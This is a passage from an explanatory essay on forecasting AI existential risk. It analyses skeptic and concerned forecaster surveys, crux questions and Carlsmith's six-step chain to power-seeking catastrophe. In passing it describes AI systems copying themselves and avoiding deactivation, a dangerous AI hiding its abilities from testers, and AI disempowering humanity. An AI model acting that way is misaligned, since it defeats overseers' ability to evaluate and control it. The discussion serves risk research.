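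In percentage points, however, the two groups differ most on a good outcome. The concerned group gives 38% to a future in which well-being rises above 8, and the skeptics give it 13.5%, a difference of 24.5 points. They differ by 12 points on intentional extinction. The three kinds of extinction account for less than a fifth of the total difference across all 11 rows of the table.

The forecasters who feared extinction from AI more were also more confident of a very happy future. They expected AI to transform the world for better or worse, whereas the skeptics put more probability on futures in which AI arrives and life stays roughly as good as it is now, or people hardly use it. The skeptics' low p(doom), 0.12%, therefore did not reflect greater optimism about the technology.

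The skeptic medians add up to 78%, and the concerned medians to 91.5%. Medians taken across different people needn't sum to 100%. In addition, five skeptics left "other" blank although their remaining answers didn't sum to 100%, and the organisers discarded four of another skeptic's answers because of a mistake in the question. The missing 22% is therefore not a probability that the skeptics gave to some other future.

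The figures for "other" may be too low. When the organisers asked skeptics what they expected instead of doom, one answer was that people and AI would evolve together and gradually merge. That fits none of the ten outcomes cleanly, yet the skeptic median for "other" was 1%. The students who saw the pruned fault tree gave too little probability to whatever it left out, but so many answers here were blank that it is hard to say whether the same thing happened.

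The survey measured well-being, not control, so some people would count part of the concerned group's 38% as doom. The survey also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, that person sees at least a 50% chance of displacement by 2045 but only a 35% chance that any of the six bad outcomes happens by 2100. They must therefore give at least 15% to futures in which AI displaces humans and none of the six happens. Some participants said they didn't necessarily consider displacement bad.

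A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this question hard to interpret, because AI might count as the main force even if people had only chosen to follow AI advisers that served their interests. The reader also thought that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it could be misleading.

### The next thousand years

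The survey then combined the six bad outcomes, the first six rows of the table, and asked when one of them would occur.

| When one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% and conclude that the skeptics see a 30% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the other group a 40% chance. Adding up the first three rows instead gives 39.6% and 39%. The results differ because the skeptics' four medians sum to 109.6%, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

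The more interesting difference is in the timing. Suppose that each column describes one person, and that the world reaches 2100 without any of the bad outcomes. The concerned person has 65% of her probability left, of which 4 points are for bad outcomes later on. The skeptic has 92.4% left, of which 32 points are for later bad outcomes:

- concerned: 4 ÷ 65 ≈ 6%
- skeptic: 32 ÷ 92.4 ≈ 35%

If people get through this century safely, the skeptic becomes more worried than the concerned person. The concerned person presumably expects the decisive developments in AI to happen long before 2100, so a civilisation still doing well by then would have survived the main danger, while the skeptic expects that danger to come later.

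The two groups also disagreed about when AI will displace humans. The median skeptic answered 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". When the organisers asked how powerful AI could exist by 2100 and leave humans in charge for another 350 years, skeptics gave several reasons. Machines that can do 95% of cognitive work may still need people for important parts of the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag far behind software, and an AI without physical abilities would have difficulty accumulating power. Companies or governments may also decide against deploying AI widely because of its cost or dangers.

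In one exchange about the speed of progress, a skeptic argued that AI companies could already hire far more researchers if extra brains were so valuable, and that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. A concerned participant replied that companies can't find and train thousands of top researchers quickly, but could make as many copies of an AI researcher as their computers could run. Another skeptic pointed out that the computers and chip factories would take years to build. They disagreed about how many years one step would take, but the answer could move a large share of the risk from one century to another.

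### How much of the agreement is arithmetic?

It is tempting to conclude that the two groups mostly agree and differ only about extinction. Some of the apparent agreement, though, comes from the way the question changes. Four pairs of medians from the project show this:

| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
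| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The ratio falls at every step, but the gap in percentage points is wider in the second and third rows than in the first and narrows only at the thousand-year horizon.

Widening the event will almost certainly shrink the ratio between two people's probabilities. Suppose two people give extinction 20% and 0.12%, and both give 10% to other disasters. Their probabilities for "extinction or another disaster" are 30% and 10.12%. The ratio drops from 167 to 3, although neither person has changed her mind and the gap is still almost 20 percentage points. Someone could therefore make two camps look close by adding outcomes on which they already agree.

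Ratios between tiny probabilities are also unstable. Superforecasters should be far steadier than the college graduates whose estimates fell sharply when they answered in odds, but a skeptic who moves a decimal point by one place on a whim still changes the ratio by a factor of ten.

The organisers selected the groups for their disagreement about existential catastrophe, so the ratio should be largest there. If they had selected 11 people who were sure of a golden age and 11 who were sure there would be none, the widest gap might have been in the row for well-being above 8, with a smaller one on extinction.

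The thousand-year result has less of this weakness, since the gap in percentage points does shrink. But similar totals can combine different outcomes. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's medians for bad outcomes before 2100 and under 1% of the skeptics'. Nobody asked how the probabilities for later centuries divide between extinction and misery. The skeptics may think AI probably won't kill everyone in any century but expect life to become wretched for a while at some point in a thousand years.

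The answer options may also have raised both groups' totals. The timing question offered three periods in which something bad could happen and one option in which it never did, so its ignorance prior for a bad outcome is 75%. In the linear anchoring model with w = 0.85, totals of 40% and 30% would come from evidence that supports about 34% and 22%. Both groups would then be less worried, but about as far apart as before.

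The survey shows that people with extremely different answers about extinction can agree about whether powerful AI is coming and give similar total probabilities for long-run disaster. Its medians can't be used to infer what experts or superforecasters in general believe, because it had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose all of them for their views and their willingness to discuss them.

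### The search for a crux

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's views of the risk by 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 37 questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did.

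The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can find effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating outside controlled settings. Two versions of this question were the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question was the strongest crux for seven pairs.

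Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they start 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

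To find the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues need a single probability for the crux, and they average the pair's odds to get about 22%. The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Resolving the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would narrow the original gap by about one point, or 5%.

The small improvement comes almost entirely from the case where testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find the abilities, the pair ends up further apart, because her estimate rises by more points than his. And she can't expect the answer to move her in any particular direction. Her present estimate is already the average of her two conditional forecasts:

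0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

If we used her own 31.5% probability for the crux, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. The gap narrows only because Blake thinks the event is less likely than she does. The institute says in its summary that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The deadline for the crux is the end of 2030, and most of the other questions have the same one. A positive answer would affect some individuals much more than Blake. One skeptic would go from 0.02% to 5%, on the grounds that an AI able to spread like a virus could do great damage after a single mistake. But a concerned participant called Ume would go *down*, from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to escape would hide the ability from its testers, so one that demonstrated it openly would probably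 be on our side. Two people can therefore agree completely about what the testers found and move in opposite directions. (A question about explosive economic growth divided the participants in the same way.)

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's probability of AI extinction rose to at least 5%. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

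Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people they trust to change their minds only in response to important news than that both groups were just following their friends. But the groups trust different people, so the skeptics might not see a change of mind among alignment researchers as evidence.

The two groups had different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived.

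In a forum discussion, Blake objected that AI could develop in a nearly infinite number of ways, and that the concerned group found it far easier to imagine the disastrous ones than the harmless ones. For example, an AI might want only a quiet place and a few solar panels so that it could do mathematics forever. Tetlock's scenario exercises produced the same kind of bias.

The usual reply relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. The moderator pointed out that even exploring the universe or creating beauty takes energy. If instrumental convergence holds, the number of harmless goals Blake can think of doesn't matter much, because many of them lead to the same dangerous behaviour. Blake accepted that a very intelligent being would need some resources but doubted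 that it would have to take them from us. Counting scenarios can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how strongly AI systems with different goals tend towards the same sub-goals.

### Have the skeptics just not heard the arguments?

Field's survey of AI experts offers some support for the idea that people are less worried because they are unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. He asked the experts how well they knew several of these concepts. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

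The connection is weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. The differences look larger on a more specific belief. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

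Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers. About a tenth of his sample worked in AI safety, and they would know the vocabulary and share the concern whichever way the causation runs.

His own experiment also suggests that reading would do little to close the gap. He assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. A five-minute text is a weak test, and the 2023 project was a far stronger one. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours with the arguments and the people who make them, and moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Ignorance of the arguments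 therefore can't explain their skepticism, though it may explain why some AI researchers are unworried.

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute compared them with the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

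| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The typical expert had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the typical superforecaster in 2035. The superforecasters were less worried about extinction, and their forecast of this result was less accurate.

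That favours the experts, though by less than the averages suggest. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than four. On questions within their own fields, experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. Elsewhere, the experts' expectation of rapid change made them less accurate. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and a true figure of 0.01 million.

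The typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that predicts no change. This somewhat supports the skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The assumption worked well for most of the 38 questions but failed on AI, the subject of the dispute.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. So neither the low figures nor the high ones can be defended on the grounds that better forecasters give them. But the accuracy score covers subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster could do well on those without knowing anything about AI.

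Faster progress should matter most to skeptics whose optimism depends on timing. One of them said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If AI is reaching milestones years earlier than he predicted, some of the danger he expected in those centuries may come in this century.

The participants didn't expect progress alone to bring them together. Their quick forecasts for a question about AI solving new mathematical problems implied, by Rosenberg and colleagues' measure, that learning the answer would leave the typical pair slightly further apart. But in 2023 they spent about ten minutes per question predicting their own reactions, and people may not know in advance what will change their minds. The organisers could find out by asking the same 22 people for the time split again. If the skeptics' disagreement is mainly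 about timing, some of the 32 points they placed after 2100 should have moved into this century.

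## Can two people share a number and expect different futures?

Two people can give the same probability of doom and disagree about what leads up to it. Suppose Nora thinks AI will probably improve slowly for the rest of the century, but that rapid progress would have an even chance of ending in doom. Felix expects rapid progress and thinks people will probably manage it. To keep the arithmetic simple, both rule out doom without rapid progress.

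| | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of doom if it happens | 50% | 12.5% |
| **p(doom)** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Rapid progress without doom | 10% | 70% |
| No rapid progress | 80% | 20% |

The third row comes from the law of total probability, the general form of the earlier formula for doom with and without AGI. If S₁ to Sₙ are scenarios that form a partition, then

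P(doom) = P(doom | S₁) × P(S₁) + … + P(doom | Sₙ) × P(Sₙ)

Each P(doom | S) is a forecast of the probability of doom if scenario S happens. Nora's total is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and Felix's is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. The scenario without rapid progress adds nothing to either total.

Now suppose both read about a breakthrough that doubles the odds of rapid progress. Nora's odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%, and her p(doom) rises from 10% to 17%. Felix's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%, and his p(doom) rises from 10% to 11%. Once rapid progress is evident, Nora's p(doom) is 50% and Felix's is 12.5%. Nora has believed all along that rapid progress would be this dangerous, though someone who had heard only their original answers might think she had panicked.

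People can also give very different probabilities of extinction from AI and still agree about what would cause it. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the probability at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that transformation is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. They should agree almost completely by 2031, when they will know whether it happened.

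### Would explosive growth be good news?

In the 2023 project that brought AI skeptics and concerned participants together, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be by 2100 if it did. The median concerned participant gave such growth a 43% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2%. The highest forecast of growth among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%.

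A participant's group was a weak predictor of whether growth would alarm or reassure them. Ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. In the concerned group, five would raise their estimates and six would lower them. Among the skeptics, five would raise their estimates, two would lower them and four wouldn't change them.

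Vincent and Stella were both in the concerned group, but they gave some of the most opposed answers. The last row of the table is calculated from their forecasts using the law of total probability.

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of growth above 15% | 35% | 52% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Overall risk | 30% | 10% |

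Vincent thinks economically useful AI and AI that could end the world have a lot in common, so explosive growth would be a sign that dangerous AI exists. He also expects companies to adopt new systems slowly. Growth could therefore stay gradual while AI approached dangerous abilities, which helps explain why he still sees a 13.9% risk without explosive growth.

Stella noticed that the question's definition of world output excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth above 15% would mean that people had built enormously productive AI and kept control of it. For a catastrophe to follow, people would probably have to build a still more powerful system that their methods could no longer control, and the earlier systems would have to be unable to help. She also considered a war or another failure of coordination, but found that contrived.

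If Vincent was thinking of growth of any kind, he and Stella were partly estimating different events. But this detail can't explain every drop in the risk estimates. Xander, another concerned participant, would drop to about 25% because such a year would mean that superintelligence almost certainly existed and had not killed everyone within that year.

Vincent is three times as worried as Stella overall. If the growth comes, he will be sixty times as worried as she is, and if it doesn't, she will be more worried than he is. If both had put the chance of growth at 9% and kept their conditional forecasts, both would have reported a risk of 18%. Someone comparing only those two answers couldn't have told that one of them saw growth as a sign of danger and the other saw it as a sign that the danger had mostly passed.

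Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated each event in these conditional forecasts as a clue about the kind of world they would be living in. A law requiring safety tests might make AI safer, yet someone could reasonably be more worried after hearing that it had passed, because legislators may have acted only after something alarming happened. Likewise, the forecasts don't measure how growth itself would change the risk, so Stella's 1% doesn't imply that governments could prevent a catastrophe by stimulating the economy.

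### What economists disagree about

Even extremely capable AI may not produce 15% economic growth. Karger and colleagues separated AI capability from growth in their 2026 survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, in which AI is, respectively, an assistant, a collaborator, and better than people at most tasks. The scenarios cover what AI can do, regardless of how widely people use it, and an ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human.

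Participants forecast the US economy under each scenario, and also gave an overall forecast that took all their uncertainty about AI into account. These are the medians for around 2050:

| Group | Annual growth: overall / if progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force: overall / if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
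| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The groups' overall growth forecasts are within half a percentage point of one another, but their forecasts for growth if AI progress is rapid span almost two points. The groups seem to agree about growth partly because none of them considers rapid progress likely, so their forecasts for that case hardly affect their overall figures.

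Even under rapid progress, no group's median comes near 15%. The economists expected that, even with machines surpassing people at most tasks, the US economy would grow a little more slowly than it did between 1951 and 1973, when it grew by about 4% a year. They pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build. But they were much less certain about growth in this scenario. Their median range for growth around 2050, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure, ran from 1% to 7%.

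Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the disagreement concerns which scenario will come, and how much concerns what would follow from it. They use variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. Imagine picking a scenario according to the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, then one of the growth rates she considers possible in that scenario. The result varies from draw to draw for four reasons, and their shares of the variance for growth in 2030 are:

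| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will come | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will come | 0.3% |

(The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, because the survey asked for full ranges only for rapid progress and overall.)

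If we set aside each person's own uncertainty, about 98% of the remaining disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over how fast AI will improve.

The 0.3% is so small partly because it depends on the squared difference in average growth between the scenarios, multiplied by the variance of the probabilities that people give to rapid progress. Both are small among these economists. Rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth in 2030, and the middle half of the economists give it a probability between 6.7% and 20%. The paper's appendix invents two forecasters who expect growth of 6–8% under rapid progress and 2–2.4% otherwise, and who put the probability of rapid progress at 10% and 40%. In that example, disagreement about the scenario accounts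 for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for only 3%.

So the result for economic growth may not apply to p(doom). Nora's risk is 50 percentage points higher if progress is rapid, so a disagreement about the pace of progress would matter a great deal between people like her. The survey may also have missed people with extreme views. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and they capped growth at 10% when they combined the forecasts.

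They acknowledge another weakness, which is that two economists can both accept "rapid progress" while one imagines AI barely past the threshold and the other imagines AI far beyond it. The calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. They judge from the written explanations that this happened too rarely to change the conclusion. They may be right about the economists, most of whom expected modest effects, but the problem would be worse for forecasts of extinction, which depend heavily on how far AI surpasses human ability.

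### More catastrophe and longer lives

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) applies the same kind of scenarios to disasters. In May and June 2026, its LEAP panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median experts' answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
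|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Half of the century's risk under rapid progress comes after 2050, so the typical expert doesn't think people would be safe after living with such machines for twenty years.

Without a figure for moderate progress, we can only estimate a range for the experts' overall probability. Suppose the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 28%, 49% and 23%, the percentages from LEAP's earlier scenario question. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This range is approximate because it treats medians from different people as one person's beliefs, and because those percentages were partly forecasts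 of how the panel would vote.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and experts typically attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, so a 2% risk from AI implies a total of about 7%. In both scenarios, that leaves roughly 5% for other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The experts apparently expect rapid progress to increase the danger from AI without doing much to reduce the other dangers.

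In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and its median superforecaster gave 70%.

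The experts also gave higher probabilities to bad outcomes that many definitions of doom leave out if progress is rapid. Two of the ten largest economies are now authoritarian states, and overall the experts expected about the same number in 2040. If progress is rapid, they saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian.

The panel's next survey asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports these median expert forecasts:

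| Outcome | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million in 2023 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

They also expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades.

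Experts therefore expect people to live longest in the same scenario they consider most dangerous. Someone who becomes more confident of rapid progress has a reason to raise her probabilities of both doom and bloom, and to lower her probability of a future much like the present. If she reports only that her p(doom) has doubled, people will think she is a pessimist.

Whether longer lives and greater wealth amount to bloom depends on how we measure it. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025. Forecasters expected it to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in most scenarios, and no group's median for any scenario was above 6.1. They noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the average, and some feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. The concerned participants in the 2023 project gave a 38% chance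 to well-being above 8 by 2100. The two results may be compatible, because 2100 is sixty years later and a median doesn't measure how much probability people give to extremes. Still, they suggest that forecasters can agree about what AI will do for medicine and disagree about whether life will feel much better.

### Six steps to catastrophe

Instead of comparing scenarios, a forecaster can take one route to doom and divide it into steps. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research and engineering, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened:

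| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
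| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain, and keeps his original figures for the others, gets a similar result, about 10%.

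Two people can reach the same total while disagreeing about the steps. Suppose a woman thinks building powerful AI that doesn't seek power is almost hopeless, and gives the third step 90%. She also trusts governments to contain the damage, and gives the fifth step 18%. If she agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, her total is also 5%. But if AI systems did cause a trillion dollars of damage, the first four steps would already have happened. His figures would then imply a risk of 38%, and hers 17%.

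### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a tiny one. His example is the political forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Even odds at each hurdle implied a chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

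People are most likely to underestimate a later step when they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived five hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so even odds at the sixth are probably too low. In Carlsmith's chain, someone judging the fifth step has to imagine a world where AI systems have already overcome enough human resistance to do a trillion dollars of damage. If she pictures today's world and today's systems instead, she will underestimate the chance that AI systems go on to disempower humanity.

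Reluctance to give high probabilities has a similar effect. If six steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 53%. Someone who cautiously writes 75% for each step will get 18%.

Anchoring on the answer options could also distort the product, because each step is a yes-or-no question with an ignorance prior of 50%. In the linear model with a w of 0.85, a person whose evidence supports 90% for a step will say 84%, and one whose evidence supports 1% will say 8%. The product is therefore too low for a chain of likely steps and too high for a chain of unlikely ones. Most of Carlsmith's own figures are close enough to 50% that this matters little, and correcting his first five steps for anchoring raises their product only from 5.4% to 5.7%. A failure to imagine the earlier steps could make a much larger difference.

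Long chains of steps probably contributed to some very low forecasts in the 2023 project. Claire, a skeptic who put extinction from AI at one in a billion, argued that it would require many steps, many of them improbable. Nine steps at 10% each would give her figure. That figure would be reasonable if each step had only a 10% chance after the earlier ones had happened. But a single development, such as AI that greatly outperforms people at planning, could make several of the steps likely at once.

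The method can also produce alarming numbers if we divide survival, rather than doom, into steps. Suppose six things have to go right for humanity to survive, from solving the technical problem to preventing reckless companies from ignoring the solution. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, humanity has a 53% chance of survival and a 47% chance of doom. One way to check an estimate is to write the argument in both directions. If the resulting probabilities of doom and survival don't sum to 100%, some of the steps need another look.

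### What a single chain leaves out

Carlsmith set out to estimate only the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if every step in his chain has the right probability, his 5% is not a complete p(doom), because it leaves out dictators who use obedient AI to rule forever, engineered pandemics, and anything that happens after 2070. Other people may still quote it as if it covered everything.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's third step requires safe systems to be *much* harder to build than dangerous ones. If they are only slightly harder to build, a careless company might still release a system that seizes power. On his figures, the chance that the first two steps happen and the third doesn't is 31%. If 5% of those futures ended in the same catastrophe, his total would rise from 5.1% to 6.7%.

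A chain assigns zero risk to every future in which one of its steps fails. A forecaster can correct this by drawing a tree that keeps both branches at each step and estimating the risk at the end of each branch. But the total may then be too high, because listing more ways for things to go wrong tends to raise it. This happened when Tversky and Koehler's students judged causes of death separately.

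## Is there a correct way to divide the possible futures?

If listing more ways for things to go wrong can raise a forecaster's total, she might look for a neutral list to start from. The best-known rule for finding one is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, you give alternatives equal probabilities if you know of no reason to favour one over another. It works well for a prize hidden behind one of three doors. The ignorance priors in the psychology experiments come from applying it to whatever options a question lists.

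The principle of indifference gives doom a probability of 1/2 if the options are doom and no doom, and 1/3 if they are doom, bloom and stagnation. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander chooses the first answer, arguing that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But this person knows just as little about whether AI will bring bloom, or whether it will bring stagnation, so she should give each of those 50% too, for a total of 150%. Keynes made the same objection with a book whose cover nobody has seen. In the philosopher John Norton's retelling in *Problems for Probability*, the cover has a probability of 1/2 of being red, 1/2 of being black and 1/2 of being blue, which already adds up to 3/2.

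Alexander's model is a coin-like process with two outcomes, where you don't know which one is called "heads". The right probability of heads is 50%, because swapping the labels would change nothing you know. Doom and no doom are not interchangeable in this way. Alexander adds that nobody has zero knowledge, since everyone knows most technologies don't destroy the world.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a case in which the principle leads to contradictory answers even without a list of options. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and the problem is to find the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot.

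| Quantity assumed to be evenly spread | Full range | Range for the smaller cubes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 foot | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 square foot | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | 0 to 1/8 | 1/8 |

All three rows are about the same cubes, and nothing we know about the factory favours one row over the others.

Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI will take between 10 and 50 years. If he spreads his probability evenly over the years, the chance that it arrives within 20 is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. But he could equally spread it over the speed of progress, which must be between 2% and 10% of today's remaining distance to AGI per year. Arriving within 20 years requires a speed of at least 5%, so the chance becomes 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%.

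One remedy is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible and treat the smallest pieces as equally likely. This works for two tossed coins, where "one head" can happen in two ways. Norton objects that many problems have no finest division, since a range of colours, for example, can always be halved again. With AI, different fine divisions also give opposite answers. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms contain people, so counting each arrangement equally makes doom look almost certain. Counting each possible history of humanity equally makes survival look almost certain, because a civilisation that lasts can continue in far more ways than one that ends.

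Physicists have had to use experiments to learn which cases are equally likely. Two tossed coins have four equally likely outcomes, but two photons that can each be in one of two states behave as if there were only three, and electrons follow a different rule. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference by requiring equal probabilities only where some transformation leaves the problem unchanged. This settles some puzzles, but it is hard to see what transformation could swap extinction and prosperity while leaving the problem unchanged.

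Norton concludes that ordinary probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. To someone completely ignorant, bloom, stagnation, and "bloom or stagnation" are equally supported. But probabilities are additive, so the third must be the sum of the other two, and all three can be equal only if they are zero. Giving the possible futures equal probabilities is therefore always an assumption about the world. It needs a justification like the symmetry of a die, which the layout of a questionnaire doesn't provide.

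### Futures nobody has described

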